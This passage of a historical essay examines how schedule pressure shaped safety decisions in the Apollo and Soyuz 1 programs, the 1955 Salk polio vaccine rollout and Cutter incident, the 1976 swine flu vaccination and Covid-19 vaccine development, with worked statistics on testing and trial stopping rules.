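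NASA had reasons other than the deadline for its choice of hatch and its use of pure oxygen. It had considered a quick-opening hatch but feared that it might open by accident in space. The hatch on Grissom's first spacecraft had opened unexpectedly after splashdown in 1961. NASA had used pure oxygen on the pad before every crewed launch, mainly to protect astronauts from decompression sickness. The Senate committee concluded that this long record of success had made people complacent. In 1964 a scientist at North American Aviation had warned that oxygen was an especially great fire hazard on the launch pad, and a review prepared for NASA had cautioned that even supposedly flameproof materials would burn. NASA's staff took the absence of a fire as evidence that the risk was low, much as shuttle managers later took each safe flight as proof of safety.

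Astronauts had the right to refuse to board an unsafe spacecraft, but that right could not protect them from a danger they had not recognized. Frank Borman, an astronaut who served on the review board, testified that none of the astronauts "gave any serious consideration to a fire in the spacecraft".

Haste probably contributed more to the poor wiring and the failure to remove flammable material. In November 1967 Webb told the Senate committee that the redesign drew partly on knowledge NASA had at the time of the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". So the deadline had kept some known improvements out of the spacecraft.

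NASA testified that the problems Phillips found had nothing to do with the fire. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy replied that the spacecraft had been on the production line during Phillips's inspection and that nobody knew exactly what had started the fire. Senator Walter Mondale accused officials of trying to mislead the committee. When he asked about the Phillips report in February 1967, they said they knew of no such report, but by May they were calling the review an extraordinary effort. The committee first obtained the report from an unofficial source. Congress could not have acted as an outside check on problems NASA had kept from it.

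### What NASA changed

All later crews flew in Block II, an improved command module that NASA had been developing before the fire. After the fire, NASA added a hatch that opened outward in about three seconds. Engineers covered exposed wiring, replaced nylon spacesuit fabric with a flameproof cloth and tightly limited how much flammable material could be on board and where it could go. They tested the changes by setting fire to full-scale mock-ups. NASA first planned to keep using pure oxygen on the launch pad, but after a year and a half of tests it chose a mixture of 60 percent oxygen and 40 percent nitrogen.

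NASA also classed every test in pure oxygen as hazardous, trained rescue crews, adopted system safety methods from the missile programs and set up flight safety offices independent of the program offices. At Kennedy, staff needed the safety office's approval for every change to a test procedure. This gave safety staff more power than the Manhattan Project's safety engineers, who could only advise. NASA also told its safety officers to report directly to the head of their center. Those at Kennedy had already been doing this before the fire, so direct reporting is not enough if nobody thinks there is a danger to report.

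Outside review grew more slowly. Six of the eight members of the review board worked for NASA, though they criticized it harshly. Congress then ordered NASA to appoint an Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which could examine plans and hazards but not stop a flight. NASA also paid Boeing $73 million in one year to check how the whole program fitted together. Boeing sent 771 people to Kennedy, where some NASA staff dismissed the contract as public relations. The Boeing team found wrongly color-coded pipes that might have caused a disaster. However, Boeing also built the first stage of the Saturn V, so it was partly inspecting its own work.

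In May 1967 NASA estimated that Apollo would cost $23.19 billion in total. This was $472 million, or about 2 percent, more than the estimate before the fire, mostly because of the longer schedule. The Senate committee expected the first crewed flight to be 17 or 18 months late, and it was about 20 months late.

The committee urged NASA to put safety ahead of target dates but defended the 1969 goal as a tool for managing the program. Brooke and Percy added that a landing in the 1970s would not be a disaster.

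### Soyuz 1

The Soviet program was also under schedule pressure. By April 1967 no cosmonaut had flown for two years, while NASA had flown ten two-man missions. The Soyuz was a new spacecraft, and Soviet leaders wanted a success in time for May Day. Vasily Mishin, whose design bureau built the Soyuz, planned to launch two of them a day apart, dock them in orbit and have two cosmonauts cross from one to the other in spacesuits.

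The Space Review's *Fifty years later* reconstructs the Soyuz 1 mission from diaries, memoirs and recordings of the radio traffic. Three uncrewed tests had gone wrong before the flight. The first craft could not orient itself for re-entry and was lost. RussianSpaceWeb attributes part of the trouble to engineers moving some thrusters on craft already in assembly. The second test ended in an explosion that wrecked the launch pad. Searchers recovered the third craft, which had a hole in its heat shield, from the bottom of a lake.

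Mishin then asked the designers of each system whether people should fly next, and most said yes. Ivan Prudnikov, a department chief, objected that the improved heat shield needed more testing. Two generals, Aleksandr Mrykin and Anatolii Kirillov, objected at other stages. All three were outvoted, and none had raised concerns about the parachutes.

On March 25 Nikolai Kamanin, who ran cosmonaut training, told senior officials that "we have full confidence that the flight will be successful." On April 14 designers reported at least 101 faults in the two craft. The next day Kamanin wrote in his diary that he was not confident, but that there were "no sufficiently weighty grounds to object to the launch." Given his doubts, he should have asked for proof that the flight was safe instead of looking for proof that it was dangerous.

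Vladimir Komarov took off alone on April 23. One of his craft's two solar panels failed to open, which cut its power, and two of the systems for pointing it malfunctioned. Managers had agreed beforehand that a low charge from the panels would be grounds for canceling the second launch, and they canceled it. Two of the cosmonauts whose flight was canceled complained that the decision was too cautious.

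Komarov brought the craft out of orbit on the third attempt, lining it up partly by hand in a maneuver he had never practiced. Then the main parachute stuck in its container. The reserve tangled with a small parachute that should already have separated, and Komarov died when the capsule hit the ground at about 144 kilometers per hour.

The official inquiry blamed a design fault that let air pressure in the cabin squeeze the container and jam the parachute. The uncrewed flights had not revealed the fault because two capsules never reached the parachute stage and the hole in the third had equalized the pressure. Four drop tests had not revealed it either. According to an unofficial explanation, technicians had left the containers out of the craft while curing its heat-resistant coating, and resin had made their inner walls sticky. Mishin suspected bad packing. If either of the first two explanations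 is right, the second craft had the same fault, and its three cosmonauts survived only because of the broken solar panel and the rule for canceling their launch.

Many popular stories about the Soyuz 1 flight have much weaker support. The evidence on the main disputes comes from The Space Review, RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz-1 flight planning*, Smithsonian magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* and *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors*.

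| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Politicians pressed for an early flight | Well supported. Mishin confirmed constant pressure but denied that it led to errors |
| Senior engineers and officers objected | Documented for three people, all outvoted |
| Dmitry Ustinov, the party's overseer of the space program, threatened to strip Komarov of his decorations | One account, which nobody has corroborated |
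| Komarov did not want to fly | Doubtful. Mishin's notes show him pressing for crewed flights |
| Gagarin wrote a memo urging a delay, which officials suppressed | From the book *Starman*, whose account historians call grossly inaccurate |
| Komarov screamed curses over the radio as he fell | No credible recording exists, and his antenna was in the lines of the unopened parachute |

Even without these stories, the decision looks reckless. Early in the space race, the Soviets would complete a fully successful uncrewed flight before risking a cosmonaut. Another uncrewed test, with an intact heat shield, would have had a good chance of revealing the parachute fault. Ustinov, who had helped press for the launch, set up and directed the inquiry himself.

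### The steps Apollo skipped

The Soviet Union grounded crewed Soyuz flights for eighteen months, according to Space Odyssey Hub, and both it and the United States resumed crewed flights in October 1968. The Soviet pause contradicts part of a popular claim made in *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, an essay that holds up Apollo as a model for testing AI. According to the essay, NASA skipped no step and halted Apollo for twenty months after the fire, while the Soviet Union never paused.

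NASA stopped crewed flights for about twenty months after the fire, but the rest of the program went on. On February 1, NASA's Houston center halted its tests with people in oxygen-rich environments, though its director could still grant waivers for urgent schedule reasons. A week after the fire, Mueller announced that uncrewed flights would proceed. The first Saturn V flew in November 1967, an uncrewed lunar module (the craft that would land on the Moon) in January 1968, and a second Saturn V in April. Some engineers tested the rocket while others rebuilt the command module, and working in parallel this way exposed no crew to extra danger.

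NASA also skipped several planned steps. The table compares the flight schedule that it published in November 1967 with what it did.

| Saturn V flight | Plan after the fire | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First | Uncrewed test | Apollo 4, uncrewed |
| Second | Uncrewed test | Apollo 6, uncrewed |
| Third | Uncrewed test | Apollo 8, crew orbits the Moon |
| Fourth | First crew, with a lunar module | Apollo 9, crew tests the lunar module in Earth orbit |
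| Fifth | Lunar rehearsal | Apollo 10, rehearsal in lunar orbit |
| Sixth | Lunar rehearsal | Apollo 11, first landing |
| Ninth | Earliest possible landing | Apollo 14, third landing |

NASA therefore landed three flights earlier than the schedule had suggested was possible.

### Testing every stage at once

Mueller had taken the biggest shortcut with the rocket in October 1963, more than three years before the fire. Engineers usually flew a new rocket's first stage with dummy stages on top, then added working upper stages one at a time. In *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, Mueller (1963) ordered them to fly the first Saturn V with all three stages working and a spacecraft on top, an approach called all-up testing. He also wanted a crew on the third flight instead of the seventh. All-up testing saved at least several months.

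Wernher von Braun, whose team designed the rocket, recalled in Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that all-up testing had "an unrealistic ring". Experience had taught his engineers to make only one major change between flights, so they could tell what caused a failure. An early explosion would also have destroyed the upper stages before anyone learned how they worked in flight. Mueller replied that flights with dummy stages were a dead end, since they tested combinations NASA would never use. He had seen the Air Force use all-up testing on the Minuteman missile.

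His gamble succeeded on November 9, 1967, when Apollo 4 flew almost perfectly. The flight carried no crew, so a failure would have wasted money and time but killed no one. Engineers had fired the stages on the ground first, and they planned to take 4,098 measurements in flight, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*. The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, also flew with all its stages live, but its builders had never test-fired the complete first stage on the ground. All four N1 launches failed. The comparison is imperfect, because the N1 had a more complicated first stage and less money, but it suggests that all-up testing works only when ground tests have removed most of the faults.

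The second Saturn V flight, Apollo 6 in April 1968, went much worse than the first. The rocket shook violently along its length, an effect called pogo. Two second-stage engines shut down early, and the third stage failed to restart. Even two perfect flights would have proved little statistically, because at 95 percent confidence they could not have ruled out a failure rate as high as 78 percent. Before putting people on the next flight, NASA had to understand the faults and show that it had fixed them.

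### Sending Apollo 8 to the Moon

In the summer of 1968, the lunar module was behind schedule. George Low, who managed the spacecraft program in Houston, believed NASA could not meet the deadline unless the third Saturn V flew that year. He proposed sending a crew to the Moon in the command and service modules alone. The plan replaced a mission in high Earth orbit, according to AmericaSpace's *Content To Be Decided* (2012).

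According to NASA, managers who met on August 9 found no insurmountable technical obstacle to the plan, provided that Apollo 7, the first crewed Apollo flight, succeeded in October. They kept the plan secret under the name "Sam's Budget Exercise", which American Spacecraft's *Tastes of Triumph* describes as a cover. Mueller, reached by telephone in Vienna, hesitated because nobody had yet flown in the new spacecraft. On August 19 NASA announced only that Apollo 8 would fly without a lunar module. The basic plan was still low Earth orbit, with more ambitious options left open.

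Mueller asked Low and Phillips what the crew absolutely needed to get home. They named a working main engine to leave lunar orbit and at least 60 hours of oxygen. Backups could cover most other failures. The flight plan also gave the crew several chances to cut the mission short. They could stay in Earth orbit if something was wrong there, turn back on the way to the Moon after certain faults, or loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

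NASA made its final decision on November 11, after engineers had analyzed Apollo 7 and certified the pogo fixes. Thomas Paine, the acting administrator, heard from program managers, the military and the heads of the space centers, and telephoned Borman, who was to command the flight, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*. The review was thorough but hardly independent, since most of these people were responsible for the flight in some way.

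Unlike Mishin, Paine waited for a successful flight of the same kind of spacecraft. Apollo 7 had shown that the redesigned command and service modules could keep a crew alive for eleven days and that the main engine worked in space. The third uncrewed Saturn V flight would have given more evidence about the rocket, but little about navigating to the Moon or living near it. Apollo 8 tested both without the extra danger of a landing.

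Apollo 8's crew orbited the Moon on Christmas Eve and came home safely. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, five months before the deadline, so it is hard to know whether the shortcut was essential to meeting it. The shortcut was certainly dangerous, because Apollo 8 carried no lunar module. In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on the way to the Moon and crippled Apollo 13's service module, and the three astronauts survived by using their lunar module's engine, power and oxygen.

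## Polio vaccine in 1955 and swine flu vaccine in 1976

Each Apollo flight endangered three volunteers who knew the work was dangerous, but a vaccine program gives the same product to millions of healthy people, many of them children. A fault too rare to appear among the first thousand recipients can still paralyze or kill dozens. The United States rushed two vaccines, one against polio in 1955 and one against a feared influenza pandemic in 1976.

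The polio vaccine program had a real deadline, because epidemics came every summer and a vaccine that arrived in the autumn would be too late for that year's epidemic. Most infections caused no noticeable illness, but the virus paralyzed a few people, mostly children. American cases reached nearly 60,000 in 1952. Much of the program's money came from a charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis.

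### Killing the virus

Jonas Salk of the University of Pittsburgh killed the virus with formaldehyde instead of breeding a weakened live strain. According to AAI's *Polio Vaccine* (2026), the main reason for using killed virus was to simplify testing and get a vaccine to the public quickly. Too much formaldehyde would stop the vaccine from producing immunity, and too little would leave live virus in it.

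Manufacturers grew the virus in monkey kidney tissue, filtered out debris, added formaldehyde and kept the fluid warm for at least six days. At intervals they tested half a cubic centimeter (cc) to see how far they could dilute it before it stopped infecting cells. After two or three days, so little live virus remained that they could no longer measure it in samples this small.

Salk therefore extrapolated. On a logarithmic scale, the amount of live virus fell in a straight line for as long as he could measure it, and he assumed that the line continued. A worked example comes from Cornfield, Halperin and Moore, in *Some Statistical Aspects of Safety Testing the Salk Poliomyelitis Vaccine*. If *m* is the number of infectious doses per cc after *t* days, their straight line is

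*m* = 2,000,000 × 10^(−2.4*t*).

This predicts one infectious dose in 125 million cc after six days. Salk wrote that treating the virus for three times as long as it took to reach the limit of measurement "guarantees absolute safety".

But suppose scraps of tissue shield a little of the virus from the formaldehyde, only 0.02 infectious doses per cc. The equation becomes

*m* = 2,000,000 × 10^(−2.4*t*) + 0.02.

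After two and a half days, the straight line gives 2.00 infectious doses per cc and the new curve gives 2.02, a difference no laboratory could have detected. After six days, the new curve has leveled off at one dose per 50 cc. An injection was 1 cc, so about one child in 50 would receive live virus.

The same problem appeared in real production data. Of the 104 components one manufacturer had made for five lots, 12 still contained live virus when the treatment should have been complete. Cornfield and his colleagues compared the early measurements for those 12 with measurements for 17 components that had passed, and found no difference in the shape of the curves.

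Filtration removed debris that could shield the virus. Salk's laboratory used asbestos filters, while Cutter Laboratories, a family firm in Berkeley, California, used glass filters that let more debris through. The glass filters probably contributed to the disaster at Cutter, although Time (1955) reported that government investigators could not find the exact cause.

### How a sample can miss live virus

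Manufacturers also tested the finished vaccine, but only a sample, because testing uses it up. If live particles are scattered at random, with *m* of them per cc, and the test uses *v* cc, then

chance of missing the virus = e^(−*mv*).

If a 100-liter batch, enough for 100,000 injections, contained five live particles per liter, about 500 children would receive live virus. Yet the batch would pass a 500 cc test 8 percent of the time, because e^(−0.005 × 500) = 0.08. With one particle per liter, about 100 children would receive live virus, and the batch would usually pass.

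| Volume tested | Chance of passing, 5 particles per liter | Chance of passing, 1 particle per liter |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cc | 78% | 95% |
| 500 cc | 8% | 61% |
| 1,500 cc | 0.06% | 22% |
| 4,500 cc | Almost zero | 1% |

The formula assumes that the test detects every live particle, so real tests could do worse.

If every batch from a factory contains one live virus particle per liter, some batches will still pass the safety test by chance, and the only clue that they are contaminated is that other batches keep failing. Cornfield and colleagues therefore proposed judging the factory's record as well as the batch. In one version, the regulator would test 4,500 cc of each batch and release it only as part of an unbroken run of 20 passes. That would give about 99 percent confidence that no more than five injections in 100,000 contained live virus.

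In early 1955 the government could not have applied such a rule, because manufacturers had to send in records only for the lots they wanted to sell, not for the lots they had thrown away.

### The 1954 field trial

The Foundation tested the vaccine's effectiveness much more thoroughly than the government later checked its manufacture. In March 1954, two of the first six experimental lots failed safety tests at the government's Laboratory of Biologics Control, and another two failed the manufacturers' own tests. The Foundation's advisers postponed the trial for four weeks while Salk gave factory-made vaccine to some 7,500 children around Pittsburgh. The advisers approved lots only after the manufacturer, Salk and the government laboratory had each tested them for safety.

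The Foundation first planned to vaccinate second-grade children and compare them with first- and third-graders. Meier's *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever* reports that some health departments refused to take part. A doctor who knew a child was vaccinated might hesitate to diagnose polio, and families who volunteered differed from those who did not. The Foundation therefore randomly assigned volunteers in about half the areas to receive vaccine or salt water, and neither the families nor the doctors knew which a child had received.

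The study covered 1,829,916 children, including many who received no injection. In the randomized areas, polio paralyzed 33 of 200,745 vaccinated children and 115 of 201,229 children injected with salt water, so the vaccine prevented about 71 percent of paralytic cases. Because health departments could refuse to take part, they were able to make the trial more convincing despite the hurry.

### From trial lots to factory lots

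Meanwhile the Foundation ordered up to 27 million cc of vaccine, and in January 1955 the government laboratory began reviewing production records. Doing this work in parallel put only money at risk.

On April 12, 1955, Thomas Francis, who had led the analysis, announced the results in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Advisers met there the same day and unanimously recommended licensing the vaccine. Within hours the government licensed six companies, and by the next day it had released 13 lots.

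However, the trial had used vaccine from only two companies, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly. Cutter had made lots for the trial that passed the tests, but no child in the trial received them. Manufacturers had also removed a preservative that weakened the vaccine, and the government laboratory considered the result a technically different product. Salk had tried the new version on 6,000 children. Time noted that the 1955 vaccine differed from the 1954 vaccine and that a big difference was in the testing.

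According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), the government laboratory released most commercial lots based on the manufacturers' paperwork. Before release, it completed its own cell culture tests on only about half of the lots and monkey tests on six.

Bernice Eddy, a government scientist who tested polio vaccine at the laboratory, had already found live virus in Cutter's vaccine. Three of six lots paralyzed monkeys. She told William Workman, the head of the laboratory, but he did not act on her warning and took her off polio work. The licensing advisers never heard about her findings. Eddy had no authority to stop a license, and she could reach the people who did only through Workman, who was responsible for issuing it.

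### The Cutter cases

On April 25, the Public Health Service learned that a child in Chicago had become paralyzed about a week after receiving Cutter vaccine. By the next evening it knew of five more cases, all in California. Paralysis tended to begin in the injected limb, and some of the areas had no other known polio cases. On April 27, the Surgeon General, Leonard Scheele, asked Cutter to withdraw its vaccine. Within an hour the company had told its distributors to recover the remaining doses, but about 400,000 people had already received the vaccine.

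The Service was able to set up a national polio surveillance unit the next day because it had already prepared to track polio that summer, partly to see how long the vaccine's protection lasted. In *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall counted 204 cases linked to Cutter vaccine by late October. Of these, 79 were vaccinated people, 105 were members of their families and 20 were other people in their communities. The disease paralyzed 158 people and killed 11. More than half of the 204 had never received the vaccine, so refusing it did not necessarily protect a child.

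Later totals differ somewhat. *The Cutter Incident* (Nathanson and Langmuir, 1963) attributed more than 250 cases to the vaccine, while DocsTeach gives about 164 people paralyzed and 10 dead. The number of infections is much less certain because most infected people never have clear symptoms. DocsTeach estimates 200,000 infections, and the review *Vaccine Hesitancy* reports that 120,000 children received live virus and 70,000 of them had mild polio.

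Even by the lower counts, the rate of paralysis among people who received Cutter vaccine was close to the rate from the disease itself. There were about 40 paralytic cases per 100,000 recipients, compared with about 50 per 100,000 young children in the trial areas during all of 1954. The worst harm came from one or both of two lots, which together led to about 150 cases per 100,000 injections.

### The suspension and the new rules

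Scheele's advisers first thought the other companies' vaccine could stay in use. They changed their minds in early May, after asking all six manufacturers about every lot, including those never submitted, and learning that live virus had often survived the treatment. On May 7 Scheele recommended suspending polio vaccination, and scientists began inspecting the plants one by one.

Companies other than Cutter also had trouble. Two had recently struggled to get consistent results after long runs of good lots. One Wyeth lot was linked to several cases in Maryland, though repeated tests found no live virus in it. Scheele said there was no evidence that Cutter had deliberately cut corners. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor 2006), a review of a book by the physician Paul Offit, describes several causes, including a process for killing the virus that the manufacturers did not fully understand.

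On May 26 the Service adopted stricter rules that required more safety tests at two critical points in production, including tests on vaccine from the final containers. It also moved to make its requirements, which had served only as guides, legally binding. In June it transferred vaccine regulation from a research institute's laboratory to a separate division with more staff. In July that division assigned a scientist to each of the six plants.

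More thorough testing would probably have caught the bad lots. After the outbreak, laboratories retested 16 of Cutter's 17 lots and found live virus in all six that epidemiologists had linked to excess polio, and in two others. Between the rule change and the end of 1955, the government released 37.5 million cc of vaccine without any known link to new cases.

The slower program had a cost too. By late August, 6.5 million children had received the vaccine, instead of the 20 million planned. In upstate New York, Langmuir and colleagues reported 4.0 paralytic cases per 100,000 vaccinated children that season and 20.9 among the unvaccinated. If that gap of 16.9 applied to all 13.5 million children who missed out, the shortfall led to

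13,500,000 × 16.9 / 100,000 = about 2,300 paralytic cases.

This estimate is probably too high, because many of those children would have received the vaccine too late in the season to benefit fully, and the New York children were not randomly assigned. Still, the shortfall may have left more people paralyzed than Cutter's vaccine did. A few extra weeks of testing in April, before most of the polio season, would have done much less harm.

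### The decision to vaccinate the whole country in 1976

In January 1976, influenza broke out at Fort Dix, a New Jersey army base with 19,000 people (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, 2006). Some soldiers had a swine flu virus that scientists thought descended from the 1918 pandemic strain. That pandemic killed about 546,000 Americans, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. The Fort Dix outbreak was small, with about 200 infections, one or two deaths and mild illness in the rest, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, by the official who ran the government's infectious disease institute at the time.

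In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), had argued that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths.

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) is a review of the program written for the health secretary. It reports that Russell Alexander, a CDC adviser, had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until a pandemic was clearly under way. He told Neustadt and Fineberg that he believed in being "conservative about putting foreign material into the human body". But he had made the suggestion so mildly in the meeting that others only vaguely remembered it.

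In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, another adviser defended immediate vaccination. Stockpiled vaccine protects people only after they receive it and their immune systems respond, which takes about two weeks, and influenza can cross a country in weeks. The program's own pace supports this argument, since it vaccinated about 43 million people in 11 weeks and would have needed about a year to reach the whole population at that rate. A stockpile could therefore have come too late for most people. Even so, officials only had to order the vaccine in March, and they could have waited until autumn to decide who should receive it.

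Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against injury claims. They had reason to worry, since a jury had held Cutter liable in 1958 without finding it negligent. In August 1976 Congress passed a law under which injured people would sue the federal government instead of the manufacturers. The government could recover its costs from a negligent manufacturer. The law got the vaccine released, but it also meant that insurers, who might have wanted to limit the program, no longer had money at stake.

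### Guillain-Barré syndrome and the stop

Vaccinations began on October 1. In November, doctors began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome among vaccinated people. In this illness the immune system attacks the nerves, which can cause temporary paralysis and occasionally death.

The reports did not prove that the vaccine was responsible. Guillain-Barré cases occur every year, and doctors had linked them to more than 50 earlier events, including lightning strikes. According to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, epidemiologists had to work out whether there were more cases than usual or whether doctors were just looking harder. Most concluded that the increase was real. It came to about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 430 among 43 million. Many of the cases began within several weeks of the injection, which later influenced how long regulators wanted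 to follow volunteers in Covid-19 vaccine trials.

An ordinary trial would almost certainly have missed the problem. Researchers had tested an earlier version of the vaccine on 3,000 people, a group in which only 0.03 extra cases would be expected. The formula used earlier for live virus in a sample gives a chance of e^(−0.03), or 97 percent, of seeing none. Even a trial that vaccinated as many people as the randomized part of the polio study would have produced only about two extra cases. Surveillance after release was the only practical way to find a danger this rare.

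Officials suspended the program on December 16. By then the virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix. If it had been spreading, the benefits of the vaccine would have far outweighed this risk. The 1918 pandemic killed about 530 of every 100,000 Americans. If a vaccine prevented 70 percent of those deaths, it would on average prevent more deaths than it caused cases of Guillain-Barré whenever the chance of such a pandemic was above

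1 / (530 × 0.7) = 0.0027, or about 1 in 370.

In March nobody could have confidently put the chance lower than that. By October the virus had not reappeared for eight months, including the Southern Hemisphere's winter, so the case for vaccinating healthy young adults was much weaker. It might still have made sense to vaccinate people at high risk and store the remaining vaccine.

Polio was a known threat in 1955, but the vaccine program failed to control its factories. Manufacturing control was much better in 1976, and when tests showed that Parke Davis had grown the wrong virus, the company discarded about two million doses. The officials' mistake that year was never agreeing on what would make them reconsider the threat. Alexander had asked what information would change his colleagues' minds, but they did not pursue the question. They could have set a date in September for reviewing the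 evidence, or required a second outbreak before vaccinating everyone.

GAO's one major recommendation in 1977 was that programs based on very limited scientific evidence should have fixed points at which officials would formally reconsider them. Neustadt and Fineberg discussed it in *Reflections*, a chapter of their review. The swine flu program had no such plan, which also made stopping it harder to manage, because some of the suspended vaccine protected high-risk people against another strain of influenza too. In his introduction to the review, Joseph Califano recalled that in February 1977, when he had been health secretary for less than two weeks, he had to decide whether to release that vaccine.

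## Covid-19 vaccines, 2020 and 2021

In 1976 the United States vaccinated 43 million people against a pandemic that never came. Covid-19 vaccines, by contrast, were developed during a pandemic. By the end of November 2020, Covid-19 had killed more than 260,000 Americans and 1.5 million people worldwide, so it was obvious that each month without a vaccine would mean more deaths.

On May 15, 2020, President Donald Trump announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint program of the health and defense departments. Its goal was 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine, the first by January 2021. According to BioCentury, critics objected that no vaccine against a new pathogen had ever gone from discovery to approval in under four years. Americans outside the trials began receiving a vaccine on December 14, 2020, after about eleven months of development.

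### How the program saved time

A new vaccine normally takes ten years or more to develop, according to GAO (2021). This is partly because each step costs more than the last, so companies prefer to see the results of one before they pay for the next.

| Step | Normal practice | In 2020 | Main source of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal research | Years, mostly before any human trial | 63 days from choosing the genetic sequence to the first injection (Moderna) | Prior research |
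| Small human trials | One after another, with months of review between them | Combined or overlapping | Overlapping trial phases |
| Large human trial | Often years | Late July to mid-November (Pfizer) | Overlapping phases and a high infection rate |
| Large-scale manufacturing | Mostly after the trials | During the trials | Factories built at public risk |
| Regulator's review | About a year for a full license | 21 days for emergency use (Pfizer) | Emergency rules and priority |

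Scientists already knew from studying two related coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, that the spike protein on the virus's surface was a good target for a vaccine. Moderna and BioNTech, Pfizer's partner, had also spent years working on messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Their vaccines prompt the body's cells to make the spike, which the immune system then learns to recognize. None of the Warp Speed manufacturers had to grow the coronavirus, so a badly treated batch could not contain live coronavirus the way Cutter's vaccine had contained live polio virus.

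GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how the vaccine companies overlapped their trials. One said it would normally spend six months reviewing its medium-sized trial before starting a large one, but this time took three weeks. All six companies collected safety data from a small group before moving to thousands of people. But at least half had not finished certain animal studies before injecting the first volunteers. They ran those studies alongside the human trials or relied on data from older vaccines made the same way. One company decided it had no time to find the lowest effective dose and accepted that people might get more than they needed.

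The review *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* concludes that development went through the same steps as for any other vaccine. That is broadly right, but some steps overlapped, and the overlap was riskier than this conclusion suggests. Building factories early was parallel working, which risked only money. Starting a large trial before the small ones had ended was closer to concurrency, because volunteers took the vaccine before all the earlier results were in. Emergency use then extended concurrency to the public, who were vaccinated before the trials had finished.

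The government had committed about $13 billion to vaccines by the end of 2020. Much of it paid for doses that companies would throw away if their trials failed. Pfizer took no money for development but had an advance order worth nearly $2 billion. The funding did not remove every bottleneck. Moncef Slaoui, the program's chief scientist, had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, about ten times too many. By the end of January 2021, the two authorized manufacturers had released 63.7 million.

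Officials also backed six candidates at once. About a third of the vaccine candidates that enter human trials eventually reach the public, according to an analysis cited in *From Bench to the Clinic*. If six candidates each have that chance and their fates are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (2/3)⁶ = 0.91, or 91 percent.

The six Warp Speed vaccine candidates were not really independent, since they all relied on the spike protein. A mistake about the spike would have ruined all of them, much as a shared fault could disable every missile interceptor. The program reduced the risk of other common failures by choosing two candidates from each of three technologies. This was sensible because a promising technology did not guarantee a good vaccine. The German company CureVac, which was not part of Warp Speed, used mRNA, one of the three technologies, but its candidate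 was only 48.2 percent effective, according to *Viral vector and nucleic acid vaccines against COVID-19*.

High infection rates sped up the trials. A vaccine trial ends when enough participants have fallen ill, and in the autumn of 2020 that happened quickly. If there had been a tenth as many infections, Pfizer's trial would have taken far longer, regardless of spending.

### The large trials

Each trial randomly assigned volunteers to receive vaccine or a placebo and waited for some of them to catch Covid-19. When the two groups are the same size,

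efficacy = 1 − (cases among the vaccinated / cases in the placebo group).

Pfizer's trial counted 8 Covid-19 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, which gives an efficacy of 1 − 8/162, or about 95 percent. The FDA required an estimated efficacy of at least 50 percent, with a margin of error that ruled out anything below 30 percent.

| Vaccine | Participants | Illness counted | Cases, vaccine v placebo | Efficacy |
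|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | about 44,000 | Any symptomatic case from 7 days after dose 2 | 8 v 162 | 95.0% |
| Moderna | 30,420 | Any symptomatic case from 14 days after dose 2 | 11 v 185 | 94.1% |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | about 44,000 | Moderate or worse, from 14 days after a single dose | 116 v 348 | 66.9% |
| AstraZeneca, American-led trial | about 32,000 | Any symptomatic case from 15 days after dose 2 | 73 v 130 | 74.0% |
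| Novavax | about 30,000 | Any symptomatic case from 7 days after dose 2 | 14 v 63 | 90.4% |

AstraZeneca and Novavax gave vaccine to two people for every one who got a placebo, so their case counts need adjusting before they go into the formula. Janssen tested one dose instead of two, and partly in countries where new variants were spreading, so the figures are also not a fair ranking. The sixth candidate, from Sanofi and GSK, produced a weak immune response in older people in late 2020, and the companies had to reformulate it.

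Severe illness was rarer, so there was less evidence on whether the vaccines prevented it. All 30 severe cases in Moderna's trial were in the placebo group, according to *COVID-19 vaccines for patients with cancer*, but FDA (2020) judged that Pfizer's trial had too few severe cases for a firm conclusion.

### Monitoring boards and pauses

Neither the volunteers nor the people running a trial know who received the vaccine, so they could easily miss a pattern of harm. A monitoring board of outside doctors and statisticians can see both groups' results during the trial and recommend a halt. The National Institutes of Health convened one board for the Warp Speed trials it supported, and Pfizer had its own.

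One fear was that a vaccine might make Covid-19 worse, just as an experimental vaccine against another respiratory virus in the 1960s had worsened the illness it was meant to prevent. Pfizer's trial therefore had a numerical stopping rule. If the vaccine had no effect on severe illness, each severe case would be equally likely to fall in either group. The rule took effect if, under that assumption, a split at least as bad as the one observed had a probability of 5 percent or less. If the first four severe cases were all among the vaccinated, the probability would be (1/2)⁴, or 6.3 percent, enough for an alert. A fifth would lower it to 3.1 percent and trigger the rule. Because the statisticians had set the threshold in advance, nobody had to argue during the emergency about how many cases were too many.

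AstraZeneca paused its trials worldwide in September 2020 after a British volunteer developed symptoms of spinal cord inflammation. The British trial resumed within a week, but American regulators kept the American trial on hold until October 23. Johnson & Johnson paused its trial on October 12 after a 25-year-old male participant had a blood clot in the brain. Investigators found no clear evidence that the vaccine was responsible, and the trial restarted after eleven days. The pause had worked as intended, but the trial's safety board could not tell from a single case whether the vaccine had caused the clot or it had occurred by chance. The following spring, doctors began to see the same unusual kind of clot in other recipients, and the vaccine then seemed a more likely cause of the first case.

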